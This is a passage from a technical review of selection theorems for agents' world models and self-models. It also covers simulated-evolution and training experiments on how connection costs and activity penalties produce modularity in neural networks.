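Wentworth repaired the theorem by splitting the agent's information into two stages. The agent first sees some data and stores a summary of it, M. Later it learns which decision it faces and must choose using only M and the new information. The proof also assumes that the agent decides optimally, that storing information uses resources, and that the later decisions are varied enough. Under these conditions, M must be equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the system's possible states after seeing the data.

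Suppose one set of clues makes rain 60% likely and another makes it 80% likely. If the agent will only ever face an even bet on rain, it should bet on rain in both cases, so it doesn't need to remember which set it saw. But if it might also have to choose between the bet on rain and a lottery that wins 70% of the time, it should take the lottery after the first set and bet on rain after the second, so it has to remember the difference. With enough different lotteries, it has to store the probability itself.

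To decide well, the agent must keep in memory every distinction that some decision might depend on. It could meet that requirement by storing everything it ever saw, so a limit on storage is needed to remove the rest. In *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth describes the theorem as selecting for high performance and for models that contain little information. He concedes in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021) that the limit on storage is somewhat artificial, because the theorem does not include the training or evolution that would impose it. The memory also need only be equivalent to the posterior, so any code from which one could work out the posterior will do.

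### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, close the loophole by requiring a model to make predictions that can be wrong. Their world model gives the probability P of each next state for every state and action. The agent fully observes the environment's state and pursues goals of up to n steps. Its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

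An outsider can work out P by offering the agent a choice between two goals. One is to try the action n times and have it lead to the chosen state at most k times, and the other is to have it lead there more than k times. Suppose P is 0.3 and n is 100. A good agent will choose "more than k" when k is 10 and "at most k" when k is 60, and it will switch near 30, which reveals the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the recovered model is at most

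√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and an optimal agent, this is 0.1 when n = 51 and 0.01 when n = 5,001. The researchers also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

An agent needs the model only when it must achieve goals over several steps. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that is optimal for every goal it must reach with its first action, yet its choices are compatible with any value of P.

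Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows the agent's policy, the rule that maps situations and goals to actions, encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The method uses only the agent's choices, so a vast table of memorised responses would pass as easily as a network with a separate simulator. Researchers also use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

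### Why merging two histories costs success

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must remember when it cannot see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends their result to such environments, but still assumes that goals are fully observed. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops that assumption. It also allows the agent to choose at random and requires it to do well on average rather than at every goal.

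His proof reduces prediction to betting. A test consists of a fixed sequence of actions and an event that may follow them. The agent bets on whether the event will happen, the environment runs the actions, and the agent succeeds if it bet correctly. Let p be the probability of the event given the history, meaning everything the agent has seen and done so far, and let m be the distance of p from 1/2. The better bet wins with probability 1/2 + m and the worse one with probability 1/2 − m. An agent that makes the worse bet with probability w therefore wins with probability 1/2 + m − 2mw. Nayebi defines regret, δ, as the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent loses:

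δ = 2mw / (1/2 + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If p is 0.75 and the agent bets wrongly 30% of the time, it wins 60% of its bets when it could have won 75%, so its regret is 0.2. Wrong bets matter little when p is close to 1/2. For tests where p is at least γ away from 1/2, the regret is at least w times c(γ), where

c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ).

A robot is in a corridor that looks the same whether it came from the left or the right. The door ahead is unlocked 75% of the time if it came from the left and 25% of the time if it came from the right. If its memory is identical in both cases, it must bet "unlocked" with the same probability q in both. It therefore bets on the less likely outcome with probability 1 − q after coming from the left and q after coming from the right. These average to 1/2 whatever q is, so the average regret is at least c(γ)/2. Here γ is 0.25 and c(γ) is 2/3, so the regret is one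 third. The robot wins half its bets, while a robot that remembered where it came from would win three quarters.

Nayebi calls this merging "aliasing". He randomly draws a test and two histories that end in the same observation. He then measures how often the memory merges the two histories even though the test calls for opposite bets on them, each at least γ from even odds. The average regret is at least this probability times c(γ)/2, so an agent with low regret cannot merge such histories often.

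Bets at even odds show only which side of 1/2 a probability lies on, since an agent should bet the same way at 0.6 as at 0.9. To recover p itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between the event and lotteries with K different chances of winning, as in the rain example. The average squared error of the recovered probabilities is then at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), where δ is now the average regret on these choices. With ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01, the bound is 0.0225, so the typical error is at most 0.15.

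### What "informational modularity" requires

Corollary 3 of Nayebi's paper applies the aliasing result to tests that fall into separate blocks, such as questions about doors and questions about food. If block i makes up a share p_i of the tests, it contributes p_i times its own regret to the overall average δ. Its own regret therefore cannot exceed δ/p_i, and the aliasing within the block is at most

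2δ / (p_i c(γ)).

If γ = 0.25 and a block makes up a tenth of the tests, an average regret of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.02 / (0.1 × 2/3) = 0.30. Reducing the regret to 0.001 lowers the bound to 0.03.

The first figure is weak. An agent within 1% of the best possible success rate could still, in 30% of the draws for that block, confuse histories that need opposite bets. If such cases make up less than 30% of the draws, the bound excludes nothing. For a block that makes up less than 3% of the tests, the bound at the same regret exceeds 1, so it also excludes nothing. An agent can do very well on average while remembering little of what a rare kind of task requires.

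Nayebi's result, which the paper calls informational modularity, is that as regret approaches zero, the memory must hold the distinctions each block needs. The result does not restrict where the memory holds them. The memory can be any function of the history, such as a complete record, a single fully mixed vector, or a single number.

Suppose the questions about doors depend on a fact a and the questions about food on a fact b, each either 0 or 1. One neuron can store 2a + b. Its values 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to the four combinations of a and b, so the memory never merges two histories that need different bets. Aliasing is therefore zero in both blocks, and the agent meets Nayebi's condition. But the memory has no separate parts. Disabling the neuron destroys both abilities, and no direction in the memory serves one block alone.

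Requiring the memory to be economical does not change this. Nayebi also considers two agents whose regret on the same tests approaches zero and whose memories keep only the distinctions the tests need. He proves that each memory can be translated into the other without loss. This result allows one agent to store a and b in separate neurons and the other to store 2a + b in a single neuron, because each form determines the other exactly. Economy in this sense limits what an agent remembers but not how the memory is arranged. Nayebi's discussion nevertheless lists "modular specialization" among the regularities to expect in capable systems. Deriving specialised parts from the corollary would require a further assumption, such as the penalty on activity in the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, which favours separate neurons for some kinds of data.

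Wentworth had hoped for a selection theorem for modularity, but in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* he wrote that he knew of no general one. He suggested deriving one from the idea that evolution and gradient descent can more easily find designs that still work after small changes. If a module has many parameters but a simple connection to the rest of the system, many changes inside it will leave the rest unaffected, so modular designs should be easier to find.

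That argument is plausible, but a calculation he offers in support implies the opposite. He measures the breadth of an optimum by a determinant that, for two parameters, equals AB − C², where A and B are the curvatures along each parameter and C measures how much the parameters interact. Interaction makes the determinant smaller, as he notes, but a smaller determinant means a broader optimum, so he is wrong to conclude that the optimum is broadest without interaction. With A = B = 1, the area of parameter settings that stay within a given distance of the best score is proportional to 1/√(1 − C²). At C = 0.9, this area is 2.3 times as large as with no interaction, because a change in one parameter can compensate for a change in the other.

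### From a world model to a self-model

In an essay also called *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), Nayebi argues that a good world model implies a good self-model "just by construction", because an agent has to predict the next state from its own actions. The paper has no theorem showing this. The essay's larger subject is whether capable AI systems will be conscious. Nayebi thinks this is likely but says he has not proved that capability leads to experience, and the paper makes no claim about consciousness.

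His reason supports less than a full self-model. The world model in these theorems specifies the probability of the next state given the current state and the action. It contains nothing about how the agent chooses. Two robots with identical bodies and completely different networks could share the same world model, since pushing a block has the same effect whichever network sends the command. The argument therefore supports an action model and, if the state includes the agent's limbs or battery, a body model, at least where success depends on them. It does not extend to activation self-prediction or to monitoring of internal states.

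Each test in Nayebi's paper fixes the sequence of actions in advance, so the agent never has to predict what it will decide to do. His result on changing conditions doesn't establish a need for self-monitoring either. It shows that when the right bet depends on which of several hidden regimes is in force, the agent's memory must distinguish the regimes. The essay describes the resulting variables as tracking the agent's "internal state", but in the theorem the regime is a feature of the evaluation. Nayebi observes that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish internal states that its goals never test. By that principle, a competent agent would need to monitor its internal state only on tasks where success depends on that state in a way that its other information doesn't reveal.

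An agent can otherwise treat itself as a black box, learning which outputs lead to which inputs and ignoring what happens in between. For example, it can record that its attempts to grip succeed 70% of the time without representing whether the failures come from its fingers, its vision or its network. This record is a self-model only in the sense of an action model, because it describes what the agent's outputs do. A stronger objection is that a complete model of the world must include the agent, since the agent is part of the world, and must be able to use evidence about the agent's workings, such as a brain scan. But the theorems do not require completeness, and a finite agent could not achieve it in full detail anyway, because its model would have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on.

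Even an agent whose task is to regulate itself may not need to represent itself. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved that an observer can interpret a regulator's internal states as beliefs that change consistently with what it senses. The result covers both a thermostat regulating a room and an organism regulating its own temperature. The beliefs are about the environment, even when the agent regulates only itself. They may be trivial, and they depend partly on the interpretation the observer chooses.

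A reader of Nayebi's essay suggested that engineers could build an intelligent system and then block its ability to think about itself. Nayebi replied that this would drastically reduce its performance, because it could no longer plan effectively. An ablation experiment could test this prediction if it left intact the agent's knowledge of what its actions do, since nobody disputes that removing that knowledge would harm planning. The introspection experiments he cites in support test whether language models can detect their own states, not whether they need this ability to perform well.

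### Compression and limited bandwidth

*Thou art rainbow*, an essay on consciousness, argues instead that a brain represents a self because doing so is efficient. Its premise is that limited bandwidth forces a brain to send many different signals through one narrow channel. The essay proposes that compressing these signals produces a "self-pointer", a single compact representation that links perceptions, actions and memories to one subject. It uses this account to explain why experience seems to belong to someone and seems impossible to break down further.

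A bottleneck forces a system to discard information, but which information it keeps depends on what is useful for later decisions. The system does not need to store a quantity that never changes. If every signal in the channel belongs to the agent, a "mine" label always has the same value, and the most compact code would omit it. The label becomes useful when it varies, for example when the agent has to remember whether it or somebody else moved an object. This problem affects Schmidhuber's compression argument less, because a network can store lasting facts about the agent's body in its weights, but such facts are not a pointer that the network keeps active.

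The bandwidth argument therefore rests on several empirical premises: that the system has such a bottleneck, that information about the agent passes through it, and that the compressed form is a single representation rather than one spread across many signals. According to the essay, systems without the bottleneck would remain competent but be less inclined to report that their experience is impossible to explain. If so, good performance does not require the bottleneck.

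Hammond (2026), in *Time to take AI consciousness seriously*, argues that learning is a form of compression and that there are only a few ways to compress data well, so networks that share a bias towards simplicity should arrive at similar representations. Because the brain is extremely efficient, he expects networks trained in a similar enough environment to arrive at brain-like solutions. He also suggests that further training for long tasks could give language models a stronger and more coherent self-model. He concludes that AI consciousness is plausible enough to investigate, but doesn't claim that it has been established.

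Almost all of this rests on empirical premises rather than on the mathematics of compression. Experiments would have to show that good solutions are few, that ordinary training has a strong enough bias towards simplicity, and that a language model's task is close enough to a brain's. Similar information also need not mean similar structure, since one neuron storing 2a + b holds the same information as two that store a and b separately. Another empirical premise is that the human self-model helps make the brain efficient. It might instead have evolved for social life, or for dangers that a language model never faces. Hammond also gives a different reason to expect a self-model in language models: they learn to represent "self and other" from human text, and developers then train them to keep up a consistent persona. Finding a self-model in a language model trained this way would not show that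 compression had produced it.

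## What simulated evolution shows about connection costs and modules

Arguments from competence and compression describe what a successful network should contain, but not how it would develop. Simulated evolution is one way it could develop, and researchers can add or remove one selection pressure at a time. The main question is whether modules evolve because they compute better or because they need fewer connections.

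### How the simulations work

An experiment starts with a population of small networks with random weights. A program scores each network on a task, copies the best ones and makes random changes, called mutations, to the copies. A mutation may alter a weight, or add or remove a connection. The program repeats this cycle with each new population for thousands of generations.

To measure modularity, researchers search for the division into groups that gives the highest Q. The formula given earlier covers only two equal groups. For any network with one-way connections, the general formula is

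Q = Σ_c [e_c / m − (out_c × in_c) / m²].

Here m is the number of connections in the network, e_c is the number inside group c, out_c is the number that start in the group, and in_c is the number that end there. The second term is the share of connections that would fall inside the group, on average, if the network were wired at random but each neuron kept its own number of incoming and outgoing connections.

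Suppose neuron A connects only to C, and B only to D. With the groups {A, C} and {B, D}, each group contributes 1/2 − 1/4, so Q is 0.5. Adding a connection from A to D lowers each contribution to 1/3 − 2/9, so Q falls to 0.22. Also adding one from B to C reduces Q to zero. Because the search picks the best division it can find, even random wiring usually scores above zero, so a Q value means little without a comparison.

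### Changing goals and costly connections

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon repeatedly changed the goal during evolution but kept its subgoals the same. One of their tasks uses an artificial retina with four pixels on each side, where certain patterns on each side count as objects. The goal can switch between detecting objects on both sides and detecting an object on either side. Networks that evolved under such changing goals were modular, while those that evolved under a fixed goal were not and took longer to adapt to a new goal.

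Modules can make it easier for a network to switch goals. Suppose one part of a network outputs 1 if there is an object on the left and −1 if there isn't, and another part does the same for the right. A final neuron adds the two outputs to its bias and answers yes if the total is positive. With a bias of −1, it answers yes only when both sides contain an object, but with a bias of 1, one object is enough. A network with separate detectors can therefore switch goals by changing only the bias, while a network that mixes the two halves may need many coordinated changes. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) later solved a simple model of this process mathematically in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*.

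This mechanism rewards networks for adapting quickly, not for using few resources. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, point out that nobody knows how many natural environments change in this way, or whether they change fast enough. They kept the retina goal fixed and penalized connections instead.

The networks had eight inputs, up to 14 neurons in three hidden layers and one output. Each trial evolved 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations, and each condition had 50 trials. In one condition, selection depended only on the share of correct answers across all 256 pixel patterns. In the other, selection also favoured a low connection cost, which was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The cost affected selection only a quarter of the time, so performance still mattered more.

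| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate groups | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with neurons that solved each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

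The adaptation tests started from networks that already solved the first task perfectly, so better starting scores cannot explain why the networks evolved with a connection cost adapted faster.

Several controls suggest that the connection cost caused the difference. Replacing the cost with a random second score did not have the same effect, but a cost based on the number of connections did. When Clune and colleagues shuffled the positions of the inputs, the median Q was still 0.35, so the groups did not depend on the left and right pixels being far apart. Making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them neither reduced the number of connections nor produced modules.

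A separate search looked for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity (Q). It found perfect networks at many combinations, including some with high connection costs and little modularity, so selection for performance alone would do little to favour modules. Among the perfect networks with lower connection costs, Q tended to rise as cost fell. The search could have missed a low-cost, non-modular solution, but this is still good evidence that modules save connections on this task.

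The connection cost raised Q partly for reasons unrelated to dividing up the task. It also raised Q, though by less, when the networks had to report whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. Even among randomly generated networks, those with lower connection costs tended to have higher Q. The separate left and right groups, and the neurons that solved each half, are therefore better evidence than Q alone that the networks divided the task, though weaker evidence than ablation.

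In *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives*, Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen (2019) rewarded the modularity score Q directly. This produced the most modular networks on the retina task, but only 22% of them separated the left inputs from the right. Rewarding that split raised the figure to 92%. On a task with no separate halves, both rewards led to worse performance than selecting for performance alone.

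### A cost can divide the problem without raising Q

A connection cost may also lead networks to build a complex answer from simpler ones. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues tested this on a logic problem with eight inputs. One way to solve it is to check whether both inputs in each pair are on, then whether exactly one of the two pairs in each half passed, and finally whether both halves passed that second test. The score depended only on the final answer, so the networks did not have to follow these steps.

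Networks evolved with a connection cost solved more of the intermediate steps and were more modular and more hierarchical. A network counted as more hierarchical if its neurons varied more in the share of the network their outputs could reach. Networks evolved without a cost tended to combine all the inputs in the first layer. They eventually performed about as well, but took longer to evolve a solution.

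The researchers then kept the connection cost but also selected against modularity. Q fell to about the level of the networks evolved without a cost, yet the new networks still solved more of the intermediate steps and adapted faster to a related task. The cost therefore favored networks that divided the problem, even when their wiring did not form distinct groups. Mengistu and colleagues caution that sparse wiring itself might explain some or all of the faster adaptation, because a network with fewer connections has less to change.

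### When sharing neurons works better

When there is no penalty for connections, networks that share neurons between tasks often learn faster than modular ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* (Bullinaria, 2007) studied this by combining evolution with gradient descent. Each input was a 5-by-5 image containing one of nine patterns in one of nine positions, and the network had to identify both the pattern and the position. Evolution set the learning rates, the range of the starting weights and how many hidden neurons served one task or both. Each network then learned from random starting weights, and the fastest learners produced the next generation.

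With squared error loss, the networks evolved separate hidden neurons for each job. But with cross-entropy loss, which is better suited to choosing between categories, they evolved to use every hidden neuron for both jobs, and they learned faster.

The difference comes from how the two losses correct mistakes. If an output is o and should be t, the correction is proportional to

- (t − o) × o(1 − o) for squared error
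- t − o for cross-entropy.

Suppose the output is 0.99 and should be 0. Squared error multiplies the correction by an extra factor of 0.99 × 0.01, making it about a hundredth as large as with cross-entropy. When two tasks share neurons, learning one can push an output for the other to a badly wrong value, which squared error then corrects very slowly. Either separate neurons or cross-entropy avoids this problem. When Bullinaria allowed any mixture of the two losses to evolve, the result was almost pure cross-entropy and fully shared neurons. Sharing remained the best arrangement in networks with 9 to 1,000 hidden neurons.

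On this task, modules evolved because they reduced interference under a weak learning rule, not because they saved neurons or connections. But on another pair of tasks, each of which sorted points into two categories, modular networks learned fastest even with the better loss and no limit on connections. Selection for better computation can therefore produce modules, but Bullinaria found no general rule for predicting when it will.

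Limiting the connections gave a more consistent result. In the image task, a hidden neuron that serves one job connects to half the outputs, while one that serves both connects to all of them. If h of the H hidden neurons are shared, and each neuron keeps all its connections to the outputs it serves, the fraction of possible connections in use is

f = 1/2 + h / (2H).

With 72 hidden neurons, a limit of three quarters of the possible connections leaves room for 36 shared neurons, and a limit of one half leaves room for none. Evolution could have kept more neurons shared by randomly removing some of their connections, but in the simulations the number of shared neurons fell almost linearly as the limit tightened, reaching about zero at one half. Below that level, modules evolved on every pair of tasks Bullinaria tried. Modules made the best use of scarce connections, but networks still learned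 faster with more connections.

### Networks that did not evolve towards a better design

All these networks were small, except for some of Bullinaria's, and interference might become a bigger problem as networks grow. *The relative efficiency of modular and non-modular networks of different size* (Tosh and McNally, 2015) compared three designs at two sizes, 25 and 145 nodes, including the inputs. In the modular design, each group of eight inputs fed its own four hidden neurons, which made two modules in the small network and twelve in the large one. The second design was fully connected, and the third was random, with the same number of connections as the modular one. The networks had to pick out 100 randomly chosen examples from 256, and only their weights could evolve.

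With 25 nodes, the modular design did worse than the fully connected one. With 145 nodes, it did better after 1,000 generations, but there was no significant difference by 10,000. The modular design outperformed the random sparse one at both points. Its advantage over full connection also depended on the setup. In three variations, the large modular network did clearly better in one, about the same in another and worse in the third, where the neurons responded less sharply to their inputs. Modules therefore helped large networks in some settings, but the benefit was modest and was mostly faster evolution.

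Tosh then tested whether this benefit was enough to make modules evolve. He started with the fully connected 145-node network and let evolution change its wiring as well as its weights, with no penalty on connections. In each generation, each of the 4,608 possible connections between the inputs and the hidden neurons had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching on or off, and every active weight changed slightly. The ten best of the 50 networks each produced five copies. He repeated the experiment 20 times, for 10,000 generations each.

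The evolved networks were no more modular than controls in which Tosh randomly rewired each input but kept its number of connections. They also scored considerably lower than networks of the same size with fixed wiring, including the modular design, so better designs were possible but evolution had not produced them. Tosh attributes this to gradual changes leading the networks into "local attractors", states that networks rarely improve on or escape through further small changes.

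He then tried smaller and larger networks, a different task, slower changes to the weights and faster changes to the wiring. In other runs he started with no connections between the inputs and hidden neurons, let the weights adapt between rounds of rewiring, or made the loss of a connection permanent. None of these variations produced significant modularity.

Another possible explanation is that selection had little control over how many connections the networks kept. In the first experiment, they ended with an average of 2,306, with a margin of error of 14. Chance alone would leave 2,304, half of the 4,608, because switching on and switching off were equally likely. The constant rewiring, at almost five switches per network in each generation, may also have kept their scores down, a problem the networks with fixed wiring did not have. Tosh reports other simulations in which the wiring did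 evolve in some way, and he acknowledges that the end states might not be ordinary local peaks.

The results of the experiment with permanent connection losses are harder to explain by random rewiring. Without selection, a connection would have had less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving all 10,000 generations. Selection must therefore have preserved the connections that remained, yet these networks were even less modular than the random controls. A more decisive test, which Tosh mentions but did not run, would start from the modular design and see whether evolution keeps it.

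Dividing the work was also less useful in his task than in the retina task. Each of the twelve groups of inputs went through all 256 combinations of eight zeros and ones in its own random order, so any single group was enough to identify the example. The modules in the fixed design did the same job with different information, whereas the retina task required a separate judgment about each half of the retina.

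Copying existing parts was more promising. Tosh trained one small module, duplicated it along with its weights and gave the copy new inputs. Repeating this produced networks with 2, 4, 8 and 16 modules. Scores dropped after each duplication but generally recovered to a higher level. Recovery took longer in larger networks, so a real population might lose the new design before it became useful. The copying itself created the modules, and it also added neurons and new information, so the experiment shows that evolution can improve a network by duplicating parts, but not that the network is better because it is modular.

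Selection for better computation produced modules in only some of Bullinaria's experiments, while a cost or limit on connections produced them much more consistently. One likely reason is that a connection cost rewards small steps. Removing a single unnecessary connection lowers the cost immediately, even if the network is still far from modular. A computational benefit that depends on having a complete module doesn't reward the steps toward building one.

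*Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) shows that connection costs can fall without modules forming, though it is a weak test of whether modules can evolve. The study used reservoirs, which are recurrent networks whose internal connections stay fixed after random generation while training adjusts only the output weights. Simulated evolution selected the reservoirs solely for how accurately they predicted a chaotic system. Their average connection cost, which combined total weight, density and path length, fell from about 68 to 29, but their average modularity (Q) stayed within 0.002 of zero.

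The paper nevertheless describes the networks as settling at an intermediate modularity of 0.44. That figure is rescaled so that the lowest modularity score (Q) in the population becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Individual values ran from −0.028 to 0.036, so a Q of zero becomes 0.028/0.064, or 0.44. The networks therefore had essentially no modular structure as measured by Q. Evolution could adjust only five settings, such as the size and average number of connections, and a random generator then placed the connections. Evolution could therefore reduce the wiring but could not directly arrange it into modules.

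### What carries over to gradient descent

Some of these results do not depend on evolution. If the accurate network with the lowest connection cost for a task is modular, that is true whichever search method is used. The retina experiments therefore give a reason to look for modules wherever training penalises the same kind of cost, but they do not show that gradient descent would find them.

Gradient descent cannot directly minimise the number of connections, because that number does not change smoothly as a weight approaches zero. Training must instead use a substitute, such as a penalty on absolute weights, and Qian and colleagues found that this made networks sparse without making them modular. But the traps that stopped Tosh's networks may not stop gradient descent. Simulated evolution makes random changes and selects networks by their total score alone, whereas gradient descent calculates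 a useful direction in which to adjust every weight at once.

Even within simulated evolution, whether modules emerge depends on how mutations change the weights. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) found in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* that mutations that add a random number to a weight generally do not produce sparse or modular networks. Mutations that multiply a weight by a random number do produce modules when separate groups of inputs affect separate groups of outputs. According to a conference abstract on the same work, this is because multiplication barely changes a weight that is already near zero, so weak connections tend to stay weak. For example, multiplying a weight of 0.01 by 1.5 gives 0.015, while adding 0.5 gives 0.51.

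Gradient descent falls between these two rules. It adds a correction to each weight, but in a network with several layers, the size of that correction depends on the other weights along the same path. In the equations of Saxe and colleagues, pathways that start with weak connections therefore grow slowly at first, much as they would under multiplication. Because of this similarity, gradient descent might plausibly also leave unneeded connections weak, but the evolutionary experiments cannot establish that.

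The retina networks were also small, with at most 129 weights and biases, and they were scored during evolution on every possible input, so they never had to handle an unfamiliar example. Bullinaria's networks are closer to ordinary practice because they learned by gradient descent, but evolution still determined which hidden neurons served which outputs. Their modules therefore show which arrangements allow the fastest learning, not whether gradient descent would create them in a fully connected network.

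## Training experiments that add or remove efficiency pressures

Evolution determined which hidden neurons handled which task in Bullinaria's experiments, whereas Béna and Goodman left this to gradient descent. They fixed only the wiring, linking two groups of neurons with anywhere from one connection in each direction to every possible connection, and measured how much the groups divided the work between them.

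### Two groups joined by few or many connections

Each group saw one of two handwritten digits. If both digits were odd or both were even, the network had to report one of them; otherwise, it had to report the other. This task suits modules well because each group can identify its own digit and needs only one bit from the other group, which is whether the other digit is odd or even.

Béna and Goodman measured the division of labour in three ways:

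- Probing: they froze the trained network and trained a second network to identify each digit from one group's activity alone.
- Ablation: they trained a readout to identify the digits from both groups together, then masked one group and recorded the loss of accuracy.
- Correlation: they checked how much more similar a group's activity was for two examples that shared a particular digit.

Each measure gives a score for every group and digit, rescaled so that 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. If M(m, k) is the score of group m on digit k, the network's specialisation is

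F = |[M(0, 0) − M(0, 1)] − [M(1, 0) − M(1, 1)]| / 2.

Suppose a probe reads a group's own digit with 91% accuracy and the other digit with 28%. Guessing would give 10%, so the rescaled scores are 0.81/0.9 = 0.9 and 0.18/0.9 = 0.2. F is 0.7 if both groups follow this pattern, and 0 if each group carries both digits equally well, however accurate the network is.

All three measures stayed low over most of the range and rose sharply only as Q approached 0.5, its maximum for two equal groups. Specialisation was still weak when Q passed 0.4. With 25 neurons in each group, a Q of 0.4 leaves about 69 of the 625 possible connections between the groups in each direction, far more than the single bit requires.

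The researchers then varied the size of the groups, the number of cross-connections and the correlation between the digits. When each group received its own digit, specialisation depended most on the number of cross-connections. When both groups received both digits, specialisation was weaker and depended mainly on group size. The groups specialised when they became too small for either to identify both digits alone. This second result is better evidence that scarcity causes specialisation, because the wiring did not assign a digit to either group.

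Scarcity alone was not enough to produce specialisation when the digits were strongly correlated. Specialisation was stronger when the two groups received letters from separate sets, because learning to read one set helped less with the other. A narrow layer of five neurons before the output also increased specialisation.

The design of the output changed what the measures could detect. In some networks, each group had its own output, and the more confident group gave the answer. Often one group made all the decisions, which required both digits, so it scored as unspecialised even though deciding and supplying information are different jobs. With a shared output, the groups specialised more, and did so under less extreme scarcity.

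The scores also changed from moment to moment within a single trained network. With many cross-connections, specialisation dropped as soon as the groups began to communicate. If one digit appeared before the other, both groups represented it at first, and the second group switched to its own digit when that digit appeared.

Accuracy rose with the number of cross-connections, so the most specialised networks were not the most accurate. The experiment also doesn't compare specialised and unspecialised networks at equal accuracy. Béna and Goodman imposed the scarcity of connections instead of letting training balance the number of connections against performance. Their results make it plausible that scarcity causes groups to take on different functions, but don't show whether gradient descent would create the groups.

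The theoretical paper *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* argues that a modular architecture does not guarantee specialised modules. But modules can specialise quite reliably when there are no connections between them. Qian and colleagues built networks with a separate block of layers for each input, followed by fully connected layers that could have done the same calculations. Once the blocks were at least two layers deep, they computed the separate functions themselves, even when the fully connected part was deeper.

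### Penalties on wiring length, and pruning

To see whether the groups themselves can form, experimenters have to start with mixed wiring and charge for it. One way is to give every neuron a position and add

λ Σ d_ij |w_ij|

to the loss, where d_ij is the distance between neurons i and j, w_ij is the weight that joins them and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight of 0.5 across a distance of 4 then adds as much as a weight of 2 across a distance of 1, so training favours connections between neighbours.

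Béna and Goodman discuss two projects that penalized connections during training: the spatially embedded recurrent networks of Jascha Achterberg and colleagues, and the "brain-inspired modular training" of Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark. The resulting networks had modular and small-world features. In a small-world network, most connections are local, but a signal can still reach any neuron in a few steps. Béna and Goodman point out that both projects needed more than the penalty on connections. Achterberg's group added a term for how signals spread through the network, and Liu, Gan and Tegmark periodically swapped the positions of neurons.

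Swapping neurons can help because gradient descent cannot move them. If two neurons that work together start at opposite ends of a layer, gradient descent can only weaken the long connections between them. Swapping one of them with a neuron nearer its partner leaves the network's function unchanged and can immediately shorten the wiring, producing a more efficient arrangement that small changes to the weights don't lead to. These projects are therefore evidence that penalizing long connections can contribute to the formation of modules, but weaker evidence that the penalty is sufficient under ordinary gradient descent.

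Pruning, which removes weak connections, is a simpler way to make a network more efficient. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) tested whether the surviving connections fall into groups. For each group, it calculated the share of the group's total connection weight that leads out of the group. The sum of these shares is called the n-cut. It is 0 when there are no connections between groups, and about 3 when connections are placed randomly among four equal groups, because about three quarters of each group's weight then leads out.

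As a control, the researchers shuffled each network's weights 320 times, which kept the weights and sparsity the same but changed where the weights were. If pruning produced low n-cuts merely by leaving few connections, the shuffled networks should have had them too. They trained ten networks on each of three image sets. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, every network had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled versions. About two thirds did on handwritten digits, and only one in ten did on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs.

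That is a large difference between datasets for an effect attributed to efficiency, since the researchers pruned the networks in all three cases. The grouping was also weak. The paper describes the trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense", though less so than the random ones. However, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) later found that image classifiers, including some at the scale of ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, were often highly clusterable and had locally specialised clusters.

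### Noise that grows with activity

Qian and colleagues provide the clearest case of modules forming inside a fully connected network. Their network had four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and four outputs. Each output had to match a different random nonlinear function of one input, so the ideal solution was four separate channels. But a network can also mix the inputs in one layer and separate them in a later one, and there are vastly more ways to do that.

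Networks trained with no noise, or with random noise of constant size added to every neuron, were dense and had no modules. When the noise grew with the neuron's activity, the connections formed four groups, one for each function. The equivalent penalty on weighted activity had the same effect without any noise.

In the mixed solution, an output that should follow only the first input also receives signals from the other three, which must cancel out. Noise disrupts this cancellation. When Qian and colleagues added noise to networks after training, those trained with the weighted-activity penalty performed better than those trained with an ordinary squared-weight penalty, provided there had been enough training data for modules to form.

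In control experiments, the penalty had less effect in networks of tanh or sigmoid neurons, whose activity levels off for large inputs. A penalty on activity alone also produced modules, but it left some neurons permanently inactive. Multiplying activity by the outgoing weights avoids this, because a neuron with weak outgoing connections then adds almost nothing to the penalty and can still become useful later.

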